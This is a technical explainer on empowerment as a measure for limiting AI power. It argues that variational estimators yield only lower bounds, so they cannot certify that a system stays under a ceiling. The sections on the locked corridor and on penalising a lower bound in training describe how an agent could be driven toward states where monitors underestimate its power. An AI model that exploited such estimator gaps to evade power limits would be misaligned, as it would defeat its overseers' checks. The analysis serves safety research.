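# Empowerment as a limit on AI power: why variational estimators give lower bounds and certification needs upper bounds

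## Empowerment and why a ceiling on it needs an upper bound

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Roughly, it counts in bits how many different futures the agent could bring about by choosing different actions, with a discount for futures it can reach only unreliably. A robot has almost no empowerment in a sealed cupboard and much more in a hallway with a ring of keys. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a drive that an animal or a robot could follow when nobody has given it a task. Researchers in AI safety later adopted it for other purposes. Some want to keep an AI system's empowerment low, and others want AI systems to keep people's empowerment high.

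Keeping an agent's empowerment low requires a limit, and a limit is of little use unless someone can check that the agent stays within it. Nobody can calculate empowerment exactly in large environments, and the usual methods estimate a lower bound on it. These methods can show that an agent exceeds the limit but not that it stays within it, because the true value may be higher than the estimate.

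### Entropy, divergence, information, capacity

The vocabulary comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and a small example can introduce it. A cart approaches a fork in its track. Its driver can steer left or right, but the steering is faulty, and 11% of the time the cart takes the branch the driver didn't choose.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it:

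$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and an even choice among 1,024 rooms has 10 bits. Once the driver has steered left, the cart's branch still has an entropy of 0.50 bits, because of the 11%. *Conditional entropy*, written H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X.

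*KL divergence*, named after Kullback and Leibler, is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the driver steers left half the time. An onlooker who cannot see the steering gives each branch a probability of 50%, while one who sees the driver steer left gives them probabilities of 89% and 11%. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.50 bits.

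*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

For the evenly steered cart it comes to 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits. The right-hand form, which *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) uses, is an average over actions of how far each action's consequences lie from what happens overall. If every action has the same consequences, every term vanishes. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats instead of bits; one nat is 1.443 bits.)

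A *channel* is the set of probabilities p(y|x), here the behaviour of the steering. The *source distribution* p(x) is how often the driver picks each command. Mutual information depends on both. If the driver always steers left, the steering is as good as it was before, yet command and branch now share no information at all, because the command never varies. *Capacity* removes the dependence on the driver's habits by taking the best case:

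$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The cart's capacity is 0.50 bits, and choosing each steering action equally often attains it. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that in communication, capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably.

### Capacity applied to an agent

Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the sender's message and its later observations as what arrives. Their examples were cases in which having more options means doing better: sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee, the number of available moves in a game of Othello. Most later work replaces the observation with the state of the environment. In the form that Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give, the agent starts in state s, carries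 out a sequence A of K actions, and ends in state S′:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a|s)} I(A;S'\,|\,s)$$

Here ω is the source distribution over whole action sequences. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different end states the agent can reach. Empowerment can never exceed log₂ of the number of available action sequences, because an agent cannot transmit more information than its actions can encode.

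Because empowerment is a maximum over policies, it measures what an agent could do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, where the option of jumping adds to its empowerment even though it would never jump. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows. It can never exceed empowerment, because that policy is one of the candidates in the maximum, but it can be far smaller. An agent that always does the same thing has zero effective empowerment, however much it accomplishes.

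Two choices in the definition of empowerment can make its value too low for a safety case. The first is to measure influence at the agent's own sensors, as the original definition does. Klyubin and colleagues explicitly excluded influence that the agent never perceives, which makes sense for a drive but much less sense for a limit. In their model, the sensors receive everything by way of the world state, and processing a signal cannot add information to it, so empowerment measured at the sensors never exceeds empowerment measured at the world state. The second is to fix the whole action sequence in advance ("open loop"), which can understate the influence of an agent that reacts to events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend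 on what the agent has seen so far. This version is never smaller than the open-loop one.

### Who has proposed it for AI safety

In the first decade of work on empowerment, researchers computed it in order to increase it. Agents that seek it balance poles, stay clear of walls and pick up keys. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, under the heading "Penalize Influence", Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested penalizing empowerment instead, so that agents would avoid doing damage and also avoid positions from which damage is easy. Their example is a cleaning robot that should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A penalty on empowerment would in principle discourage this, because the bucket widens the range of things the robot could do to the room. They did not think the idea worked as stated, partly because a switch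 that blacks out a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment.

In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner objects that empowerment changes abruptly with the horizon K, which is chosen arbitrarily. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of the agent's empowerment relative to a baseline, to discourage irreversible damage. They concluded that this would miss some side effects, and that maximising empowerment instead would encourage the agent to interfere with its surroundings. Krakovna and co-authors reached the same conclusion about the penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020).

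Turner also developed a rival measure, called POWER. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and normalised to exclude the reward of the agent's current state. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Critics cited in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) say the generality of this result depends on the assumed distribution of rewards.

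A second group of proposals concerns human power. Salge and Polani propose that a robot preserve or raise the empowerment of the person it works with. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) designs an AI objective around a related metric for whole populations, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out a version that aggregates from single goals to individuals, then to all people at one moment, then over time. Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes furthest, arguing that a safe AI need not learn human values in detail if it empowers humans. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* cites work by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner showing that even empowerment objectives can disempower bystanders.

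### A locked door

The following example shows how much potential influence can differ from observed influence. Both the example and its arithmetic are original to this reference.

An agent in a corridor makes 20 moves, each a 0 or a 1. If the first 10 moves match the code of a lock, the last 10 select one of 1,024 rooms, and the agent is in that room after the twentieth move. Otherwise, the agent is still in the corridor.

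The agent can reach 1,025 end states (the 1,024 rooms and the corridor), and the environment is deterministic, so the agent's empowerment is log₂(1025), about 10.0 bits. Under the source distribution that attains this value, the agent enters the correct code 1,024 times out of 1,025 and chooses evenly among the rooms.

Now let the agent press buttons at random. It hits the code with probability 1/1024, so it ends in the corridor almost every time, and each particular room comes up about once in a million attempts. Because the environment is deterministic, the mutual information equals the entropy of the end state:

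$$\tfrac{1023}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1024}{1023} + 1024\cdot 2^{-20}\cdot 20 \approx 0.0014 + 0.0195 \approx 0.021 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 1/480 of the true empowerment. A tester who runs 500 random trials has a probability of (1023/1024)⁵⁰⁰, about 0.61, of never entering the code. The log is then identical to one from a corridor with no door, where empowerment is zero. The tester needs about 3,070 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the door open at least once. Doubling the length of the code, and lengthening the sequence to 30 moves to match, leaves empowerment unchanged but cuts the information under random play to about 0.00003 bits.

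Watching a competent agent does not necessarily help us measure its empowerment. Suppose the agent knows the code and always walks to room 700. Its end state never varies, so its effective empowerment is zero, less than that of the agent pressing buttons at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out more generally that purposeful behaviour tends towards determinism, whereas the distribution that attains capacity has to be random.

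The example also illustrates Turner's complaint about the horizon. With K = 19, the agent is in the corridor whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero, but increasing K to 20 raises its empowerment to ten bits.

It may be unfair to credit ten bits to an agent that does not know the code. Cannell raises much the same objection. A private key is only a string of digits, so some sequence of keystrokes would give any internet user control of cryptocurrency worth billions, and a naive capacity calculation includes that control as if the user already had it. This is a defect when empowerment is used as a drive, but less clearly one when it is used as a safety limit. A limit ought to hold in bad cases, including those where the agent finds a code on a note or in a file. But a ceiling that treats every password as known will rule out nearly any system with a network connection, however well its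 operators guard their secrets. To exclude unguessable codes, a designer has to replace empowerment with a quantity that depends on what the agent can work out, and must then defend a claim about the agent's abilities as well as one about its environment.

### What a bound proves about a threshold

Let τ be the most empowerment that a regulator or a developer is willing to allow. This is a *ceiling*: the requirement is E ≤ τ. Suppose that E itself is out of reach but two other numbers are available, a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with

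$$L \le \mathcal{E} \le U$$

If U is below τ, so is E, and the system complies. If L is above τ, so is E, and the system violates the requirement. If L is below τ, E may still be above or below τ, so L alone can't establish whether the system complies.

Suppose the ceiling in the corridor is τ = 5 bits. The information under random play is 0.021 bits, which is a valid lower bound and far below the ceiling, but the agent's empowerment is twice the ceiling. A check is *sound* if it never passes a system that violates the requirement. The check "pass if L is below τ" would pass this agent, so it is not sound. A better computer or a larger sample of random play would not make it sound, because 0.021 bits is already the exact information under random play, which is not the quantity the ceiling limits.

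The rule "pass if U is below τ" is sound for any valid upper bound U, but it can be useless if U is too loose. Twenty binary moves cannot carry more than 20 bits, so U = 20 is correct in any environment, but it can't show whether the agent is under a 5-bit ceiling. Someone who knows that there are only 1,025 end states can lower U to 10.0 bits. That is the exact value here, so the agent rightly still does not pass. If an engineer welds nine-tenths of the rooms shut, leaving 102 open, there are 103 end states and U falls to about 6.7 bits. With only 30 rooms open, U is log₂(31), just under 5 bits, and the system passes, whatever the code is and whoever knows it. This argument requires knowledge of the building but no trials.

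A lower bound is still useful because it can catch violators. If an estimator finds the code and reports 9 bits, it has shown that the agent exceeds the ceiling. But an estimate below the ceiling doesn't show that the agent complies, and it is weaker evidence of compliance the more the agent's influence depends on rare or elaborate sequences of actions.

### Penalising a lower bound in training

The same inequality causes more trouble when the estimate feeds back into training. Suppose a developer follows the suggestion of Amodei and colleagues and subtracts a penalty for empowerment from the agent's reward R, with some weight λ. Exact calculation is too slow, because the standard algorithm enumerates the possibilities and their number grows exponentially with K. So the developer uses a lower bound L of the kind that Mohamed and Rezende introduced for maximising empowerment. Write the shortfall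 of the estimate as g = E − L, which is never negative. Then

$$R - \lambda L = R - \lambda\mathcal{E} + \lambda g$$

A penalty on a lower-bound estimate penalizes the agent's true empowerment, as intended, but also rewards the agent for the amount by which the estimate falls short. Training can lower the penalty by making the agent less powerful, or equally well by moving it into situations where the estimator underestimates its empowerment more. The objective doesn't distinguish the two, and a developer watching the penalty fall can't tell from the curve which has happened.

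Suppose the agent could do its job equally well from the locked corridor or from a hall with four open doors, one for each of four moves. The hall has an empowerment of 2 bits, and any reasonable estimator will detect all of it. The corridor has 10 bits, but an estimator trained without examples of the code being used will detect almost none of it. The penalty therefore drives the agent to the corridor, which has five times the empowerment of the hall. Gradient descent on the underestimate is enough to cause this, without any deceit by the agent.

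This conclusion is deduced from the inequality, not from experiments on empowerment penalties. The general mismatch is familiar, though. *CLUB* (2020) presents an estimator meant to bound mutual information from above, and calls lower-bound estimation "inconsistent" with minimising mutual information, which it gives as a reason to develop upper bounds. The problem doesn't arise when the aim is to maximise the quantity, because any increase in a valid lower bound raises the amount of empowerment that is guaranteed, whether the increase came from the world or from a better estimator. Lower bounds suited the people who developed these methods, because they worked in a field where the goal was for agents to seek empowerment.

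Even an exact penalty on empowerment would have faults. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent could reduce its empowerment by smashing a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

### A floor on human power

Proposals that protect human power impose a *floor*, requiring a person's empowerment to stay above some threshold τ. The roles of the bounds are then reversed, so a lower bound above τ certifies that the requirement is met and an upper bound below τ shows that it is violated.

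| What is known | Ceiling on the AI (E ≤ τ) | Floor for people (E ≥ τ) |
|---|---|---|
| L is above τ | violated | met |
| U is below τ | met | violated |
| τ lies between L and U | undecided | undecided |

For a floor, "pass if L is above τ" is a sound check, because an estimator that misses some of a person's influence can cause a false alarm but cannot hide disempowerment. If the person in the corridor knows the code and the estimator does not account for this, the monitor wastes effort by flagging someone who is in fact well off.

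In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot maximises a person's empowerment while a laser barrier blocks the person's way but does not harm the robot. The robot moves in front of the laser when the person is near enough to pass, and it avoids crowding them. The proposal also has the robot maximise its own empowerment, as a stand-in for self-preservation, so it aims to increase human power but puts no ceiling on the robot's.

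Lower bounds on human power can even come from ordinary records of use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person's empowerment is at least as large as *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting course of events. Goal revelation is in turn at least as large as a figure computed from how often people achieve the goal they pursue and how often the course of events would satisfy a goal picked at random. If there are four equally likely goals, and people achieve the one they pursue 90% of the time and otherwise achieve none, then a random goal is satisfied 22.5% of the time and the formula guarantees about 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. Leaving aside sampling error and mislabelled goals, such a log is enough to prove that the people in it have at least 1.5 bits of empowerment, but no comparable log could be used to prove that an AI system has at most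 1.5 bits.

A minimum level of human empowerment, set in bits, can still rule out the arrangement that helps the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an environment in which a robot can either let a person flip seven switches unrelated to any of the person's four goals, or let the person pursue those goals. Over three steps, the switches give 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal, while the helpful arrangement gives about 3.7 bits and certain success. A robot that maximises human empowerment picks the switches, and a 5-bit minimum would also exclude the helpful arrangement while allowing the switches.

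Heitzig and Potham avoid this by building goals into the metric. For each goal that a person might have, they take the probability V that the person would attain it, raise it to a power ζ, add up the results and take the logarithm:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty scores log₂ k. They prefer ζ above 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. They also prove that W is an upper bound on empowerment in one-step environments if ζ = 1, the goals are the possible outcomes, and the person acts fully rationally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations that meet these conditions, each with eight actions and five outcomes. On average, W was 1.23 bits, exact empowerment 0.59, goal revelation 0.50, and the guaranteed lower bound on revelation 0.27.

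This is not a defect for Heitzig and Potham, who want W to be high for its own sake and do not use it to estimate empowerment. Using W to certify a floor on empowerment would be the corridor tester's mistake in reverse, because it would treat a high upper bound as proof of a high value. For a machine, however, a low W would prove low empowerment, provided that the probabilities V are those of the best possible play. In the corridor, the formula gives the exact answer, log₂(1025), but calculating it requires already knowing that every room can be reached.

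## How variational estimators approach empowerment from below

Most neural estimators of empowerment rest on Barber and Agakov's 2003 inequality for the mutual information under one source distribution. Finding the best source distribution is a separate problem and adds a second shortfall. The starting state is fixed throughout, so the formulas omit it.

### Guessing the action from its result

An observer who sees where an agent ended up can reliably guess what it did only if different actions have different consequences. From the observer's side, the mutual information is H(A) − H(A|S′). The experimenter chooses the source distribution and can therefore calculate the first term. The second requires the true probability of each action given the result, p(a|s′), which nobody knows in a large environment. Barber and Agakov replace this probability with a learned guess q(a|s′), called the decoder.

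Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm shows what the substitution costs:

$$I(A;S') = H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a|s')\big] = H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a|s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s')\,\|\,q(\cdot|s')\big)\Big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only lower the total:

$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a|s')\big]$$

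The bound is below the true value by exactly the dropped term, the expected KL divergence between the true decoder and the learned one. Training the decoder to predict actions better shrinks this gap and raises the bound. As long as the averages are exact, the bound can't exceed the true value.

Mohamed and Rezende chose this bound largely because its averages run over pairs of action and result that actually occurred. The environment's transition probabilities enter only through these samples, so an agent can estimate the bound by acting and recording what happens, without specifying those probabilities.

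Take a machine with two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.9 and the other lamp with probability 0.1, and the agent presses the buttons equally often. The action has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the lamp leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. (This is also the capacity, because an even choice is the best source for a symmetric machine.) Now suppose the decoder gives the matching button a probability of only 0.7. The bound is

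$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.7 + 0.1\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.363 \text{ bits}$$

The shortfall of 0.168 bits is the KL divergence between the true odds and the decoder's:

$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.168 \text{ bits}$$

Overconfidence also lowers the bound. A decoder that assigns probability 0.99 to the matching button yields 0.323 bits, and one that assigns 0.9999 yields −0.33 bits. The negative figure is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless because mutual information is never below zero.

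### Scoring pairs with a critic

A decoder has to output a probability distribution over whole action sequences, which is hard when the actions are numerous or continuous. A critic f(a, s′) has an easier job. It gives each pair of action and result a score, which can be any real number, and training pushes the score up for pairs that belong together. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed how the main critic-based bounds follow from Barber and Agakov's. The critic becomes a decoder once its scores reweight the source distribution:

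$$q(a|s') = \frac{p(a)\,e^{f(a,s')}}{Z(s')}, \qquad Z(s') = \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}\big[e^{f(a,s')}\big]$$

Substituting this decoder into the bound cancels the entropy H(A) and leaves

$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[f(a,s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(s')}\big[\log Z(s')\big]$$

The first term rewards high scores on real pairs, and the second stops the critic from giving high scores to everything. The second term is hard to compute because it requires a separate average over all actions for every result. Three well-known bounds replace it with something larger that is easier to compute. Because this term is subtracted, the replacement makes the total smaller, so it is still a lower bound.

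The Donsker–Varadhan bound uses the fact that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

$$I_{DV} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[f\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

The second average now runs over mismatched pairs, each with the action from one trial and the result from another. MINE, an estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural critic on this expression. Poole and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound once sample averages replace the exact ones.

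The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses the inequality log x ≤ x/e, which holds for every positive x:

$$I_{NWJ} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[f\big] - \tfrac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

This removes the logarithm around the average, so random samples give an unbiased estimate of the bound, but the bound now depends on the overall level of the scores. For example, a critic for the two-button machine that scores matching pairs ln 1.4 and mismatched pairs ln 0.6 is equivalent to the 0.7 decoder. Its Donsker–Varadhan bound is 0.252 nats, or 0.363 bits, the same as before. Its NWJ bound is −0.116 nats, but adding 1 to every score raises that to 0.252 nats. For any given critic, the NWJ bound is never above the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and the two are equal when the scores are at the right level.

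InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns estimation into a quiz. The critic gets one result s′ and K candidate actions. One of them, a₁, produced the result, and the others are fresh draws from the source distribution. The bound is

$$I_{NCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(a_j,s')}}\right]$$

Starting from the NWJ bound, Poole and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on the mutual information. A shorter argument uses the critic as a decoder. If the real action is placed at a uniformly random position among the K candidates, the position has an entropy of log K, and the critic's scores, scaled to add up to one, are a decoder for it. InfoNCE is therefore Barber and Agakov's bound on the information that the result carries about the position. The position influences the result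 only through the action at that position, so this information can't exceed the information that the result carries about the action.

Even with a perfect critic, InfoNCE underestimates empowerment when K, the number of candidates, is small. With two candidates on the two-button machine, both are the same button half the time, and the quiz then provides no information, so InfoNCE gives 0.265 bits, half the true value of 0.531. The estimate rises towards the true value as K grows, and in general it can't exceed log K.

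### The search over source distributions

All of this concerns the mutual information under one source distribution ω. Empowerment is the maximum over all of them, and a tester who stops short of the best one loses a further amount. Write L(ω, q) for the bound with source ω and decoder q. The total shortfall is

$$\mathcal{E} - L(\omega,q) = \underbrace{\mathcal{E} - I_\omega(A;S')}_{\text{source gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_\omega(\cdot|s')\,\|\,q(\cdot|s')\big)\Big]}_{\text{decoder gap}}$$

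Neither gap can be negative, so they never cancel, and any source and decoder, however poor, give a valid lower bound on empowerment.

Suppose the agent presses the left button 90% of the time. The mutual information is then only 0.211 bits, so the source gap is 0.320 bits. Suppose also that the decoder still assigns probability 0.9 to the matching button. That was exactly right when the agent pressed both buttons equally often, but the decoder should now give more probability to left. The bound drops to zero, and the decoder gap is the full 0.211 bits. A decoder trained on one source can therefore give a bound of zero for another source that does carry information.

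In the locked corridor under random play, even a perfect decoder would leave a source gap of nearly ten bits.

In a small environment with known dynamics, the source gap is manageable. For a fixed channel, mutual information is a concave function of the source distribution, so hill climbing can reach the global maximum. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute capacity, converges to this maximum. Representing the source with a neural network removes the guarantee, because the bound is no longer concave in the network's weights and training uses only the action sequences that have been tried. In the corridor, a sequence with nine of the ten code digits right ends in the same place as one with none right, so local search gets no signal that it is close to the full code.

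### Two early algorithms

Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 algorithm addresses the two gaps in turn. A convolutional network first converts the agent's camera images into state vectors. The decoder network then learns from recent experience, through ordinary supervised learning, to reproduce one action at a time the sequence that led from a start state to an end state.

The source step holds the decoder fixed. The best source then has a closed form:

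$$\omega^*(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{Z}, \qquad u(a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(s'|a)}\big[\ln q(a|s')\big]$$

The source distribution favours action sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results. Mohamed and Rezende cap the entropy of the source because the maximisation can otherwise diverge, and this cap introduces the constant β. With β = 1 and exact arithmetic, the two steps are those of Blahut–Arimoto. But the normaliser Z is a sum over every possible action sequence. To avoid computing it, they train a network h that outputs normalised probabilities and a network ψ that depends only on the state, minimising the squared error between ln h + ψ and β ln q. Empowerment is then approximately ψ/β, which takes a single pass through a network to compute.

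That figure isn't a guaranteed lower bound, although the method derives from one. Squared error penalizes overshoot and undershoot equally, so ψ can end up too high at a particular state. The figure also depends on β. An entropy cap corresponds to β of at least 1, which lowers the figure, but with β = ½ the same formula would give 1.53 bits for the two-button machine, more than the 1 bit that two buttons can carry. A tester who wants a real bound can use the trained source and decoder to compute the entropy of the source plus the average of ln q over fresh trials.

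Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against Blahut–Arimoto in grid environments of at most 400 states, with a horizon of five actions. The exact and estimated maps of empowerment peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. In a two-room environment, the correlation between exact and estimated values was 1.00, and R² was 0.90. These figures suggest that the estimates rise and fall with the exact values but differ from them in scale or level. The difference hardly matters for an agent looking for the most empowered spot, as they note, because only the location of the maximum affects its choice, but a threshold in bits also depends on the level.

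*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) trains the source and the decoder together instead of alternating between them. The method needs a differentiable model of the dynamics. It draws an action from the source, passes it through the model to get the next state, and scores the pair as ln q − ln ω. Because every stage is differentiable, the gradient of the score flows back through the model into both networks. If the action distribution is too spread out for the decoder to infer the actions, the score falls, so the method needs no entropy cap.

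Karl and colleagues wrote down the equations of motion for a pendulum, but for systems with unknown dynamics they learned a model from sensor data. The inequality then applies to the learned model, so it gives a lower bound on the empowerment an agent would have if the model were exactly correct.

### From action sequences to skills

Later methods mostly replaced action sequences with *skills*. A skill is a policy that the agent selects by drawing a random vector z, and the decoder infers z from where the agent goes. The distribution over z and the mapping from z to behaviour together define a source distribution over policies. Many of these methods keep the distribution over z fixed and improve the mapping, which serves as the source step. Because skills can react to events, these methods estimate closed-loop empowerment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical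 reinforcement learning, still presents Mohamed and Rezende's bound as the practical way to compute empowerment in large continuous spaces, and traces two well-known skill methods back to it. In Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the decoder infers the skill from the final state, while in DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") it uses all the states along the way.

In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) argue that these methods learned few skills because their bound was loose for policies unlike the current one. VIC and DIAYN fit the decoder to the agent's current policy and then use it to judge changes to that policy. For a policy that behaves very differently, the decoder is out of date, just as the two-button decoder was when the agent came to favour the left button. The bound then understates how diverse the new policy is,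 so training tends not to move towards it. A decoder gap during the search therefore leads to a source gap at the end.

They fix this by giving the decoder the parameters of the policy it evaluates. A policy network can have thousands of parameters, too many to feed into one decoder, so they train a separate decoder for each parameter, in parallel. Each decoder learns what happens when its parameter varies and the others keep their current values. A matching set of value networks predicts the resulting mutual information, and the gradients of these networks update the whole policy at once.

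In a plain two-dimensional room, with skills seven actions long, the method reached 8.0 nats (11.5 bits), or about 2,980 distinct skills. VIC reached 4.1 nats in the same room, as did a version of the new method whose decoder lacked the policy parameters. When the agent saw the room as a greyscale image, the full method reached 5.7 nats, VIC 0.3, and the version without policy parameters 2.1. DIAYN scored below zero everywhere. A low score may come from a poor set of skills, a decoder that fails to recognise a good one, or both. Either way, a tester who relied on VIC to check a 10-bit ceiling would have measured 5.9 bits in the plain room, below the ceiling, even though another method found 11.5.

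Levy and colleagues describe their approach as compute-intensive. It also assumes that the agent has learned a model of the dynamics, and they tested it in environments with only a few underlying dimensions.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, took the skill-based approach to much larger environments. Their algorithm, SEE, uses InfoNCE to train a critic that recognises a skill from its starting state and a later state, where the number of steps between the two is random. The critic's score, relative to its average over random skills, serves as the reward for the skills. The expected total reward, averaged over skills, is the estimate for that starting state. A second policy then learns to reach states where the estimate is high. They write the two layers as one chain:

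$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) \;\le\; I(Z;S_+\,|\,s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

Here S₊ is the future state. The first inequality accounts for the decoder gap and the second for the source gap. The chain holds for exact expectations, which an implementation only approximates. In Crafter, a small Minecraft-style survival game, SEE agents unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements without any external reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method with the same amount of training. The empowerment estimate rose steadily as the agents learned to gather materials and make tools.

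Some design choices in SEE help the agent but loosen the bound. In Crafter, the algorithm counts only influence over the agent's inventory, because Ji and colleagues did not want agents to gain empowerment by controlling their own hunger or losing health on purpose. This lowers the estimate further, as measuring influence at the agent's own sensors would. They also restrict the critic to a simple form, in which a skill corresponds to a direction of movement in a learned space. A more flexible critic could in principle come closer to the true mutual information, but in their experiments it made training less stable and the behaviour worse. This trade-off is sensible for someone who wants capable agents, but it leaves a safety tester with an estimate whose distance from the true value nobody has measured.

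### When a model replaces the environment

Another family of methods drops the inequality and fits a simplified model of the environment whose capacity is easy to calculate. The best-known example is Latent-GCE, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Neural networks encode states and action sequences, and the encoded final state is modelled as a matrix G times the encoded action sequence, plus Gaussian noise. Another network computes G from the starting state. Training minimises both the error in predicting the encoded final state and the decoding error.

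Such a channel has a known capacity. A decomposition of G splits it into independent directions, each with a gain gᵢ that expresses how strongly actions in that direction move the state relative to the noise. The agent has a total power budget P to divide among them:

$$C = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\;\sum p_i \le P} \;\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\big(1 + g_i p_i\big), \qquad p_i = \max\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\nu} - \tfrac{1}{g_i},\, 0\big)$$

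The constant ν is the value that makes the powers add up to P. This rule is called *water-filling* because strong directions fill up first and weak ones may get nothing. If the gains are 4 and 1 and P = 1, the strong direction gets 0.875, the weak one gets 0.125, and the capacity is about 1.17 bits.

The maximisation is exact, so the model leaves no source gap. Zhao and colleagues call the result an "unbiased" estimator of empowerment, in contrast to variational lower bounds. But the formula gives the capacity of the fitted channel, which equals the agent's empowerment if the environment is linear with Gaussian noise in the learned code and the fit is right. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low.

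The two-button machine, in which each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.9, shows why. Suppose a tester misjudges that probability. The tester can use the wrong estimate in a decoder and score the decoder on real presses, or use it in a model of the machine and calculate the model's capacity.

| Assumed probability | Used in a decoder (bits) | Used as the dynamics (bits) |
|---|---|---|
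| 0.7 | 0.363 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.323 | 0.919 |

Decoder errors in either direction lower the estimate, because the average is taken over the real machine's outcomes. The estimate therefore remains a valid lower bound when a learned dynamics model only helps the decoder infer actions. For example, a tester can turn a forward model into a decoder by Bayes' rule and score it on real outcomes. If the model also supplies the outcomes, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed. A model that overstates how reliably the machine responds will then make the machine look more controllable than it is, and nothing in the calculation corrects this.

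Zhao and colleagues compared their method with variational ones mainly on stability and the shape of the empowerment map. All the methods found the centre of a box to be the best place for a ball, but only Latent-GCE consistently learned to balance a pendulum upright. Because the methods produced values on different scales, they normalised the maps and compared relative rather than absolute variation. Their reference solution for the pendulum was itself a linear approximation over three time steps. This is reasonable evidence that Latent-GCE supplies a good training signal, but little evidence that its values in bits are right. Latent-GCE did worse in the larger environments used by Ji and colleagues. In one task the agent stayed put, and in another it sometimes kicked a ball into the corner of the arena, where it could do little with the ball afterwards.

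Model-based estimates remain in use, partly because they can work from recorded data alone. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use logs of past behaviour to learn which future states each of 50 skills would lead to, including skills nobody has run. They do this by requiring the forecast at each state to agree with the forecast at the next one. A policy then learns to make the 50 forecasts as distinct as possible, and the empowerment estimate is the mutual information between skill and forecast.

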